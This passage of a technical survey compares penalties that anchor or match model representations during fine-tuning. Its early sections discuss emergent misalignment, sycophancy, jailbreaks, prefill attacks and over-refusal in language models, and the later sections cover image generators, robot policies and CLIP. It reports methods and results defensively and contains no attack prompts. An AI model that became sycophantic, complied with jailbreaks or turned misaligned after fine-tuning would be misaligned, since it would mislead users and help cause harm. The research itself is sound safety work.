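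The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with plain fine-tuning, 44.6% with the KL penalty and 39.5% with LDIFS. The answers are phrases from the passage, so the original model may already have given them a reasonable probability even though it never got one exactly right.

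### Was LDIFS the wrong kind of penalty, or too weak?

Kaczér and colleagues used a penalty weight of λ = 1 for LDIFS, the largest they tried, and 0.1 for KL. They also varied both weights. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on the security data.

| λ | LDIFS: unrelated questions | LDIFS: training domain | KL: unrelated questions | KL: training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
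| 0.01 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 25.5 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 25.2 | 19.1 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The KL results range from a mild effect to almost no learning. The LDIFS results barely change, even though λ grows by a factor of 100, and the other three datasets show the same pattern. If the penalty had held the representations in place, it should have interfered with learning somewhere, but the model learned the harmful answers, the altered arithmetic and the Faroese about as well as it did without a penalty. LDIFS was probably too weak to restrain the model at any of these settings, so the experiment does not rule out that anchoring representations could prevent emergent misalignment.

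It is unclear why the penalty was so weak. As written, the formula sums squared differences over every token, selected layer and neuron, which should make λ = 1 a strong penalty. The code may average these differences instead, which would make the penalty thousands of times smaller. Kaczér and colleagues do not report how large the penalty was or how far the representations drifted. Raising λ until the model starts to learn less in the training domain would give LDIFS a fair test.

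Both penalties use only the fine-tuning examples, yet the KL penalty also protected the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the choice of inputs does not explain the failure.

### Matching a manipulated prompt to a clean one

LDIFS gives the student and the reference model the same input. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives them different inputs to address two other safety problems. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or surrounds a harmful request so that the model answers it. In both cases the model often responds well to the plain request, so its own activations on that request can serve as the target.

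Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), runs the frozen starting model on the clean prompt and the student on the manipulated version. The loss is

$$\mathbb E_{t,\ell}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p_{\text{manipulated}})-h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_{\theta,t,\ell}(p)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ of prompt $p$ at layer $\ell$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens in the longest ending that the two prompts share. If a user writes "I like answer A" and then asks a question, the shared ending is the question. The student's activations on those tokens normally carry traces of the user's opinion, and the loss trains the student to remove them. Training on all token positions made the model behave erratically. When the manipulation comes at the end of the prompt, the shared ending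 may be only one token long.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could work. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the sycophantic prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer gave only 65%, so they matched every layer in training.

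They compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which works on outputs. BCT records the model's answer to the clean prompt and trains the student to give the same answer to the manipulated one. Each cell lists the percentages before training, after ACT and after BCT. The last column uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to test whether the model refuses too much.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
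|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

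BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally. BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT but also made the models, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash, refuse more harmless requests. ACT changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most 2.5 points.

ACT also shows that penalising squared distance over the whole representation can change a model's behaviour, even with a penalty weight of 0.0001. This is further reason to suspect that the LDIFS penalty was too weak rather than the wrong kind. The comparison is loose, though, because ACT starts with a large mismatch between two prompts, while the LDIFS penalty starts at zero and only resists drift.

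Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B. BCT reduced sycophancy while the distance between the activations on clean and manipulated prompts grew. ACT reduced that distance but barely lowered the BCT loss. The two methods evidently produce similar behaviour through different internal changes.

Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, they could make it consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained only on harmful requests that the model had refused in their plain form.

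### A wider comparison

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the comparison on five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It added two penalties, one for mismatched activations inside the MLP blocks (which process each token separately) and one for mismatched attention patterns.

The measure of sycophancy is the increase in how often a model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it. The table shows how much of this increase remained after training, averaged over the five models.

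| What the training matches | Held-out prompts | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (BCT) | 78% | 95% |
| Layer activations (ACT) | 4% | 3% |
| Activations inside the MLP blocks | 19% | 10% |
| Attention patterns | 2% | 8% |

In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, matching representations nearly eliminated the effect, while BCT did little. This contradicts Irpan and colleagues, who found the methods about equal, including on two of the same models. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, whereas Gautam and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters for one pass through 4,000 prompts. The large gains also did not carry over to a separate set of sycophancy questions, where every method lowered the average rate only from 90% to about 80%, and 50% would mean no sycophancy.

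The jailbreak results are less encouraging. On ClearHarm, the set of harmful requests that Irpan and colleagues also used, matching attention patterns lowered the average success rate of attacks from 35% to 27%. It cut the rate by about half on both Gemma models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training. BCT and MLP matching did not lower the average. The paper's summary table lists identical results for ACT and BCT, but ACT was not tested on jailbreaks, according to the caption of a more detailed table, so the ACT figures are not reliable evidence.

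Any penalty that compares activations on the prompt cannot defend against an attack in which someone supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In a language model that reads from left to right, later text cannot affect the activations on earlier tokens. The prompt activations are therefore identical with and without the attack, so the mismatch is zero before training starts. BCT compares predictions within the reply, where the attack has its effect, and it removed that effect completely.

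Matching representations also failed when users repeatedly rejected a model's answers over 20 turns. Gemma 3 27B responds with increasingly distressed replies. BCT almost eliminated the distress, while ACT and the other two representation penalties made it worse. Gautam and colleagues suggest this is because much of the text that the penalty covers has no counterpart in the clean prompt, and because the penalty constrains every coordinate of the activations when only a few may carry the distress. They did not test the second explanation by restricting the penalty to those few. Using BCT to train the model to stay calm also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%.

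BCT can also repair a weakness of inoculation prompting. Models trained with inoculation prompting behave well until someone restores the prompt used in training. When Gautam and colleagues restored it, 29% to 40% of answers were misaligned. BCT on fewer than 200 of the model's own normal answers reduced that rate by 96% to 100%. Gautam and colleagues did not test the representation penalties on this problem.

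Although the three representation penalties match different things, they change the model in similar ways. Gautam and colleagues measured each method's average shift in activations on Gemma 3 4B. At a middle layer, the shifts from the three penalties had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 with one another and near zero with BCT's. Copying the ACT model's activations at just one layer into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where ACT had corrected a sycophantic answer. If the useful change is this concentrated, a penalty aimed directly at it might work as well with less interference.

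### Penalising drift along one direction

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tried such a penalty in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026). They studied models that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless worked solutions to maths, coding and reasoning problems.

To find a safety direction, they took 520 harmful requests and paired each with a fixed refusal and with a compliant reply. They ran both versions through the original model, recorded the activations at the last token and averaged the difference between refusal and compliance. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $\hat S_\ell$ for each layer. The penalty is

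$$\frac{\lambda}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\Big((h_\ell-h^0_\ell)\cdot\hat S_\ell\Big)^2$$

where $h_\ell$ and $h^0_\ell$ are the activations of the student and the frozen original on the same training example, and $M$ is the set of penalised layers. Activations can drift freely in every direction perpendicular to $\hat S_\ell$.

Zhu and colleagues use the harmful requests only to find the safety direction, and they compute the penalty only on the reasoning examples. They argue that its effect carries over to other inputs because the adapters make the same weight change whatever the input. But the resulting shift in activations does depend on the input, so the claim needs evidence. They provide some for the 7B model, where average drift along the safety direction in the penalised layers shrank from −7.08 to 0.05 on harmful requests.

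The table gives results for two Qwen2.5 models with λ = 0.5.

| Measure | 3B: original | 3B: no penalty | 3B: penalty | 7B: original | 7B: no penalty | 7B: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Safety knowledge (%) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Graduate-level science (%) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
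| Competition maths, 2024 (%) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

The penalty brought both safety measures back to about their original levels. It may have reduced the benefit of the reasoning training, since science scores fell below those of the original models. However, each score comes from a single run on 448 questions.

The results depended heavily on which layers were penalised. Zhu and colleagues first penalised the layers where fine-tuning changed the representations of harmful requests most relative to harmless ones, as measured by $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. In the 3B model, this removed the drift in the chosen layers, 20 to 26, but later layers drifted as much as before, and the model still fulfilled 18.7% of harmful requests. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 solved the problem. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough, and adding the next four layers raised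 the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 11.3% to 19.3%. The researchers chose the layers partly using the same 300 harmful requests as in the final evaluation, so the reported gains may be optimistic.

With the penalty, the 7B model also lost much of the reasoning style that the fine-tuning data taught, and this is mainly why it became safer. It reasoned at length before answering only 18% of the harmful requests, compared with 60% without the penalty, and the replies that included long reasoning were as likely to be harmful as before. The 3B model, by contrast, reasoned at length on every request, and these replies became much safer.

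Evidence for the method is limited to these two models. The original problem did not appear when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model, a Gemma model or a Ministral model, or when they used another maths dataset, so they did not test the penalty in those cases.

### One direction or the whole representation?

The difference between this penalty and a whole-representation anchor such as LDIFS is easy to see for a single activation vector. If $\Delta h$ is its drift, then

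$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2=(\Delta h\cdot\hat S)^2+\lVert\Delta h_\perp\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta h_\perp$ is the part of the drift perpendicular to the safety direction. Zhu and colleagues penalise only the first term, while LDIFS penalises both. With the same weight, both resist drift along $\hat S$ equally, so adding other directions does not in itself weaken the protection. It weakens if the program divides the squared distance by the number of neurons, which for the 7B model makes the pull along $\hat S$ 3,584 times smaller. A larger λ would restore it, but would also hold back all the other directions, including those that the new task needs.

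A penalty on one direction avoids this conflict if the researchers know the right direction and the right layers. Zhu and colleagues derived their direction from one fixed refusal, so it may miss other aspects of safe behaviour, and their 3B experiment shows that harmful drift can persist in layers the penalty does not cover. Anchoring the whole representation does not require researchers to identify in advance what needs protection.

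The preventive steering that Kaczér and colleagues tested also acts along a single direction, though it is not a penalty on drift. It removed about 97% of emergent misalignment on average. But targeting one direction can also interfere with learning. The steering reduced learning in the training domain on three of the four datasets, and when they trained a 3B model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 91% without steering and only 38% with steering at the same strength. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their penalty with LDIFS or a KL penalty, and Kaczér and colleagues did not test a penalty on drift along one direction, so it is unknown which approach gives more safety for the same loss of learning.

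## When does matching an external model transfer useful structure?

Unlike an earlier copy of the student, an external reference can add new structure, but it can also replace good representations with worse ones. Matching an external reference plausibly helps when the reference has structure that the task requires and the student lacks. The evidence mostly supports this, although some results suggest that the student must also be able to learn that structure.

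### An image generator trained from scratch

The clearest success is REPA, short for representation alignment. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) used it to train diffusion transformers, networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It compresses a real image into a smaller array $z$, picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon$.
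2. It gives the student $z_t$ and the image's class label. The student's task is to predict $\epsilon-z$, the direction from the image to the noise.
3. It gives the clean image to DINOv2, a frozen encoder that other researchers trained without labels. DINOv2 produces a vector $y_n$ for each patch $n$.
4. It passes the student's activations $h_n$ from an early layer (the eighth of 28 in the largest model) through a small projector $P$ and compares the result with $y_n$.

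The objective, for $N$ patches, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(y_n,\,P(h_n)\big),\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

The student's early layers therefore learn to extract from a noisy image what DINOv2 extracts from the clean one.

Without the penalty, the largest generator reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) of 8.3 after 7 million steps. With the penalty, it reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, 17.5 times fewer, and 5.9 after 4 million. The saving in computation is somewhat smaller than the saving in steps, because DINOv2 also has to process the images. The gain in final quality was smaller when both generators used classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the class label. With guidance, the penalty lowered the best FID from 2.06 to 1.80.

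A student with random weights has no visual features, so almost any trained encoder can provide useful ones. Yu and colleagues tried encoders from seven families as references for a smaller generator, and all of them helped. After 400,000 steps, the FID was 18.8 without a reference and between 9.7 and 12.5 with one. They also found that ordinary training produces similar features, but slowly. Even after 7 million steps, a generator trained without the penalty had features much worse than DINOv2's for classifying images.

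More matching can make generation worse. Moving the penalty from layer 8 to layer 16 of the 24-layer generator made its features more useful for classification, raising accuracy from 68.1% to 71.1%, but worsened its FID from 10.0 to 12.1. The researchers suggest that the later layers must be left unconstrained to produce fine detail.

### Spatial structure or classification accuracy?

Yu and colleagues concluded that encoders with better features for classification make better references. A larger comparison contradicts this. In *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) trained generators with 27 different encoders and compared two possible predictors of FID. One was the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's patch vectors. The other was spatial structure, the degree to which nearby patches have more similar vectors than distant ones:

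$$\mathrm{LDS}=\underset{d(a,b)<r}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(y_a,y_b)\;-\;\underset{d(a,b)\ge r}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(y_a,y_b)$$

LDS stands for "local versus distant similarity". The distance $d(a,b)$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two patches, and $r$ is half the width of the patch grid.

An encoder's classification accuracy correlated weakly with its generator's FID, with an absolute correlation of 0.26. The absolute correlation was 0.85 for LDS, a measure of spatial structure, and between 0.85 and 0.89 for three other such measures. The large encoder PE-Core-G classifies ImageNet with 82.8% accuracy, but its generator had an FID of 32.3 after 100,000 steps. A much smaller encoder, derived from PE-Core-G and tuned for spatial tasks, has 53.1% accuracy, but its generator had a better FID of about 21. Even using SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of local edges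 from 1999 and 2005, gave better results than training without a reference.

An intervention by Singh and colleagues supports the correlation. They added DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image to each of its patch vectors. As they added more of the summary vector, classification accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the generator's FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

A small calculation shows why this damages spatial structure. Suppose all the patch vectors have length 1, nearby patches have a cosine of 0.8 and distant ones 0.2, so LDS is 0.6. Now add the same vector to every patch, representing information about the image as a whole. If this vector also has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the patch vectors, the cosines rise to $(0.8+1)/2=0.9$ and $(0.2+1)/2=0.6$. The patches differ less from one another, and LDS falls to 0.3.

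The researchers also made the opposite change, subtracting part of the average patch vector from the target and replacing the projector with a convolution, which combines each patch with its neighbours. After 100,000 steps, this improved FID from 32.4 to 18.2 with PE-Core-G as the encoder and from 19.1 to 17.0 with DINOv2. The choice of encoder mattered less with longer training. With ordinary REPA, FID across four encoders ranged from 19.1 to 32.4 at 100,000 steps, but from 7.8 to 10.4 at 400,000. With the two changes, it ranged from 7.1 to 7.8 at 400,000 steps. Spatial structure therefore seems to affect how fast the generator learns more than how good it can become.

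The explanation suggests why classification accuracy matters so little here. These generators receive the class label as an input, but they have to determine the layout of the image.

Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, separated the two kinds of information exactly. Scale each reference vector $y_n$ and each projected student vector $h_n$ to length 1, and split each into the image's average and the patch's difference from that average, so that $y_n=\bar y+\tilde y_n$ and $h_n=\bar h+\tilde h_n$. The differences sum to zero over the image, so the cross terms vanish:

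$$\frac1N\sum_n y_n^\top h_n=\underbrace{\bar y^\top\bar h}_{\text{whole image}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n\tilde y_n^\top\tilde h_n}_{\text{differences between patches}}$$

In a perfect match with DINOv2, the whole-image term contributes 0.29 of the total similarity of 1. When the researchers trained generators on one term at a time, most of REPA's improvement in FID came from the term for differences between patches. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' result, and the evidence comes from changing the penalty itself.

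The same experiments showed that a penalty cannot make a network compute information that its input does not contain. At high noise levels, the student's input shows little of the image, and with REPA alone, the student's match to the whole-image part fell to the level expected from the class label alone. Ji and colleagues therefore gave the student the average vector $\bar y$ as an extra input, and trained a separate model to supply a suitable vector when there is no real image. After 400,000 steps, this lowered the FID of the 24-layer generator from 10.0 to 3.5. The extra input also made the penalty more effective. Together, the two improved the student's representation of differences between patches by 3.4 times the sum of their separate effects.

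Other recent work also suggests that spatial structure matters. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) reports that penalising mismatches in structure as well as in individual patches improved images across several encoders. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a report on a video generator, describes spatially incoherent features as a weakness of its reference model, the video encoder V-JEPA. The developers used V-JEPA only in the early stages of training.

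*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found that REPA still helped a generator that works directly in the feature space of a pretrained encoder instead of on an ordinary compressed image. This case is harder for the explanation to cover, because such a student seems to have the reference's structure already. REPA may help because the student receives those features mixed with noise and still has to learn to recover the clean ones. If so, "lacking structure" has to refer to what the student's hidden layers compute, not to what its input format can express.

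The student may also have absorbed less than its match with the reference model suggests. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that the projector's output was more similar to the encoder's features than any layer of the generator was, so part of the match is in the projector, which most methods discard after training.

### Fourteen references for one robot policy

A robot policy being fine-tuned already has good visual features, unlike the student in REPA. Zhang and colleagues tested whether external references still help. Their main student was π0.5, a large pretrained policy, which they fine-tuned on 16 simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a laptop, with 50 demonstrations per task. They changed only the reference and trained every version for 30,000 steps.

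Each policy ran 800 trials in familiar scenes and 800 in perturbed scenes, which had five distracting objects and random textures and lighting. Without a reference, the policy succeeded in 84.0% of familiar trials and 58.1% of perturbed ones. None of the 11 off-the-shelf vision encoders used as references raised success in familiar scenes by more than 1 percentage point, and all lowered it in perturbed scenes, by 10 to 39 points.

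When the reference was VGGT, an encoder trained on 3D geometry, success in familiar scenes after 5,000 steps was 5.25 points higher than without a reference. This advantage had disappeared by 25,000 steps, and by 50,000 steps success in perturbed scenes was 12.9 points lower than without a reference. A short training run would therefore have made VGGT look helpful. Most failures were errors in positioning the gripper, although a 3D reference is meant to improve spatial precision.

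The measures that predicted success in image generation did not reliably predict a policy's success in perturbed scenes. Across all 14 references, the correlation with success was 0.17 for classification accuracy and −0.52 for LDS, and neither was statistically significant. A policy needs to separate states that call for different movements, even when they look alike. An encoder can recognise a block and map the scene accurately without clearly representing a distance of a few centimetres between the block and the gripper.

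### The behavioural structure metric

Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed the behavioural structure metric (BSM), which measures whether states that are close together in the reference's feature space are followed by similar expert actions. For one task with a set of states $S$, it is

$$\mathrm{BSM}=1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\text{mean of } d_B(i,j)\text{ over the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i}{\text{mean of } d_B(i,j)\text{ over all other states}}$$

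The behavioural distance $d_B(i,j)$ is the root-mean-square difference between the expert's next 50 movements from state $i$ and from state $j$. The score uses ten neighbours and is averaged over the tasks. A score of 1 means neighbours lead to identical movements, and 0 means their movements are no more alike than those from random states in the same task.

For example, suppose we compare four states using only one neighbour each. The expert is about to close the gripper in two of them and lift the arm in the other two. The behavioural distance is 0.2 within each pair and 1 between pairs, so each state's average distance to the other three is $(0.2+1+1)/3\approx0.73$. If the reference places each state closest to its partner, the ratio is $0.2/0.73\approx0.27$ and BSM is 0.73. If it instead groups the states by tablecloth colour, each state's nearest neighbour may come from the other pair,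 in which case the ratio is 1.36 and BSM is −0.36.

The table gives BSM in perturbed scenes and the change in success, in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning without a reference.

| Reference | BSM | Familiar scenes | Perturbed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 trained on perturbed scenes | 0.669 | +2.9 | +25.0 |
| π0 fine-tuned on the same tasks | 0.636 | −1.1 | −9.1 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.457 | −2.1 | −21.8 |
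| RADIO (several encoders combined) | 0.444 | −0.8 | −23.8 |
| SAM3 (segmentation) | 0.423 | −3.0 | −16.6 |
| SigLIP (images and text) | 0.407 | −5.9 | −22.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video) | 0.401 | +0.3 | −24.9 |
| VGGT (3D geometry) | 0.378 | −0.1 | −10.4 |
| DINO-Video (video) | 0.357 | −1.4 | −19.5 |
| DA3 (3D geometry) | 0.317 | −3.6 | −15.4 |
| CAIP (images and hand movements) | 0.291 | −3.0 | −28.0 |
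| VC-1 (first-person video) | 0.177 | −3.4 | −38.5 |
| MAE (images) | 0.133 | −3.0 | −39.0 |
| Untrained network | 0.080 | −2.8 | −51.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the student had a BSM of 0.497, higher than that of every off-the-shelf encoder. Across the 14 references, the correlation between BSM and success in perturbed scenes was 0.87. It stayed between 0.82 and 0.89 when the researchers varied the number of neighbours and the length of the action sequence. In familiar scenes, where success varied little, the correlation was 0.49 and not statistically significant.

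Three of the references were controls. The untrained network shows that the penalty can do great damage when its target has no useful structure, even though success in familiar scenes barely changes. The policy trained on perturbed scenes shows that the penalty can also help a lot. The student gained 25 points from matching this policy, whose training included 8,800 demonstrations that the student never received. This is a test of the principle more than a practical method, since anyone with those demonstrations could train the student on them directly.

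The remaining control used a fine-tuned π0 policy as the reference. This lowered success by 9.1 points even though the reference's BSM of 0.636 was higher than the student's, so a higher BSM does not always predict a benefit. The reference probably lacked some of the robustness that π0.5 already had, since it had trained only in familiar scenes and, in a separate experiment, π0 fine-tuned without a reference succeeded in only 20.6% of perturbed trials. The BSM comparison may also be unfair, because the reference was measured after fine-tuning and the student before it.

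With only 14 points, a few can also strongly affect the correlation. It falls to about 0.74 among the 11 off-the-shelf encoders, and to approximately zero when MAE and VC-1, the two with the lowest BSM, are also removed. BSM therefore identifies very poor references but does not rank the other nine. The two 3D encoders did the least harm of the off-the-shelf encoders, although their BSM was lower than DINOv2's. The study gives better evidence that behavioural structure matters than that small differences in BSM can guide the choice of encoder.

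Changing the form of the penalty did not make VGGT a useful reference. Zhang and colleagues tried four forms, and none improved success in either kind of scene. In perturbed scenes, matching one average vector per camera lowered success by only 0.9 points, whereas matching patches, attention maps or several layers lowered it by 10 to 18. The averaged penalty constrains the student least, so it also has the least potential to help.

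### The same reference with different students

If the student's own structure matters, the same reference should help some students and harm others. Zhang and colleagues tested this by aligning four policies with DINOv2, which has an average BSM of 0.509 over familiar and perturbed scenes. The last column shows the change in success, averaged the same way.

| Student | Student's BSM | Change in success (points) |
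|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.314 | +8.3 |
| SmolVLA | 0.459 | +4.3 |
| π0 | 0.522 | −4.7 |
| π0.5 | 0.544 | −11.9 |

The most direct support for the explanation is that DINOv2 helped the two student policies with a lower BSM than its own and harmed the two with a higher one. But the four policies also differ in many other ways, including architecture and fine-tuning. The weakest, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in only 17.5% of trials without a reference model, so it had the most room to improve.

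The size of the BSM gap also predicts the size of the effect poorly. For π0, DINOv2's BSM was 0.013 below the student's and VGGT's was 0.108 below, yet the two references lowered success by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.9 points respectively.

### Guidance from an untrained network

The untrained reference was the worst choice for π0.5, but an untrained reference can help a student whose architecture is poorly suited to the task. *Training the Untrainable* (Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called guidance, which spreads the reference's layers evenly over the student's and adds a $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ term to the task loss for each matched pair.

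They tested pairs of networks in which the reference's architecture suits the task better than the student's. For example, a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, whereas a ResNet gets it from convolution, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The ResNet also has skip connections, which carry activations past some layers and make deep networks easier to train.

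The first three rows of the table give the percentage of ImageNet images for which the correct class was among the student's top five guesses. The next two give accuracy on copying a sequence of numbers and on parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones). The last row gives perplexity, which measures error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Student | Reference | No reference | Untrained reference | Trained reference |
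|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers | ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Fully connected, wide | ResNet-18 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Convolutional, no skip connections | ResNet-50 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 78.9 |
| Recurrent network, copying | Transformer | 14.4 | 42.6 | 23.3 |
| Transformer, parity | Recurrent network | 72.0 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| Recurrent network, text | Transformer | 69.2 | 59.6 | 40.0 |

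An untrained ResNet-18 classifies images no better than chance, so a student cannot learn the task from it. But its architecture gives its representations a geometry even with random weights, which can help a student that lacks that geometry. The third row fits this account, since the untrained reference did not help a student that is also convolutional and differs from ResNet-50 only in having no skip connections.

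The results for the 50-layer network and the copying task are harder to explain. A trained ResNet-18 must contain more of what image classification requires than an untrained one, but it helped the 50-layer network less. Subramaniam and colleagues found that students usually reduced their mismatch with an untrained reference faster. A reference may therefore be more useful if its structure is simple enough for the student to learn. This resembles the result of Ji and colleagues, whose generator could match only what its noisy input revealed.

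Part of the benefit may come from penalising every layer, rather than from the reference's architecture, because this gives each layer its own training signal, which could help any very deep network. The researchers also used plain CKA on batches of 256, which can reward a student just for spreading its activity over more directions. A reference with random activations unrelated to the images would help separate these effects.

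Some evidence suggests that the reference's architecture matters. The researchers guided one fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer. After correcting for chance agreement, the two students' errors agreed about as much as the two references' errors did. When the researchers removed the reference after only 150 steps, the 50-layer network still avoided its usual overfitting, so guidance may mainly move the weights to a better starting point. Even with guidance, that network was still a poor classifier, with 13.1% accuracy.

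### Replacing a network part by part

*Network of Theseus*, by Subramaniam and colleagues, directly uses the idea of a better starting point. It replaces the reference's layers with another type one at a time, training each new layer and the earlier replacements together to match the original. Once all the layers have been replaced, it trains the new network on the task without a penalty.

The table gives results with CKA as the similarity measure. The first three rows show accuracy on ImageNet and the last two show perplexity on text. The networks in the "No alignment" column used the same amount of training compute.

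| Conversion | No alignment | Untrained reference | Trained reference | Reference itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 40.0 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 69.7 |
| DINOv2 to a version without attention | 68.7 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-2 to recurrent network | 119.4 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 28.0 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 22.1 |

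The untrained reference provided 94% of the trained reference's improvement for the fully connected network, and about half for the second and third rows. The contribution of learned knowledge therefore varies widely between conversions. The choice of similarity also matters, since the untrained reference did not help the attention-free version of DINOv2 at all when the penalty was on nearest neighbours.

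The order of replacement had a large effect. When the researchers froze each new layer before adding the next, errors accumulated, and the fully connected network reached only 30.7%, worse than with no alignment. Replacing all the layers at once gave 58.0%. Even the best conversions did not match the trained reference, and the researchers think the new architecture's capacity was the limit.

A fully connected network starts with almost no useful visual structure, so even the geometry of a random ResNet is an improvement. π0.5, by contrast, starts with much better structure than a random network's and can lose up to 51 points of success. The experiments also use different penalties and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison.

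### Adding detail to CLIP while keeping its link to text

In these experiments, the penalty pulls the student toward the reference without protecting what the student does better. One such strength is CLIP's link to text, which lets it classify images from written class names. DINOv2 lacks this link but represents fine visual detail better. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, tried to give CLIP some of this detail without breaking the link.

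They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs, without captions, and left its text encoder frozen. Let $s_i$ be the student's vector for image $i$, $s_i^0$ the original CLIP vector and $r_i$ the DINOv2 vector. The loss is

$$w\,\mathbb E_{i,j}\Big[\big(k_1(s_i,s_j)-k_2(r_i,r_j)\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb E_i\lVert s_i-s_i^0\rVert^2$$

The functions $k_1$ and $k_2$ are kernels, which measure the similarity of two vectors. Each is a cubic function of the inner product, $(\gamma x^\top y+c)^3$, scaled so that every vector has similarity 1 with itself. The $w$ term moves image embeddings closer together or further apart so that their similarities resemble DINOv2's. The remaining term keeps each embedding near its original position.

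The anchor protects the link to text because a small movement cannot change an image's relation to a caption very much. For any text vector $u$,

$$\big|\cos(s_i,u)-\cos(s_i^0,u)\big|\le\frac{2\lVert s_i-s_i^0\rVert}{\max(\lVert s_i\rVert,\lVert s_i^0\rVert)}$$

If the image vector moves by 5% of its length, its cosine with any caption changes by at most 0.1.

Matching DINOv2's similarities raised a large CLIP model's average accuracy from 65.3% to 66.5% on 11 datasets outside the training data, using only the written class names. CIFAR-100 alone accounts for more than 40% of that gain. Two methods that matched positions instead of similarities scored lower. Matching the two models' individual vectors through a linear map scored 65.7%, less than a point behind, while mapping DINOv2's vectors linearly into CLIP's space scored only 54.1%. The anchor was reportedly crucial for preserving the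 link to text.

The improvement was larger on tasks that depend on detail, especially when the features were fed to a new linear classifier. Accuracy at counting objects rose from 41.3% to 49.7% with a new classifier, but only from 19.4% to 21.1% with the original text encoder. The image encoder had evidently gained information that the frozen text encoder could not fully use. In the smallest CLIP model, accuracy on house numbers rose from 45.0% to 49.3% with a new classifier but fell from 31.3% to 27.4% with the text encoder.

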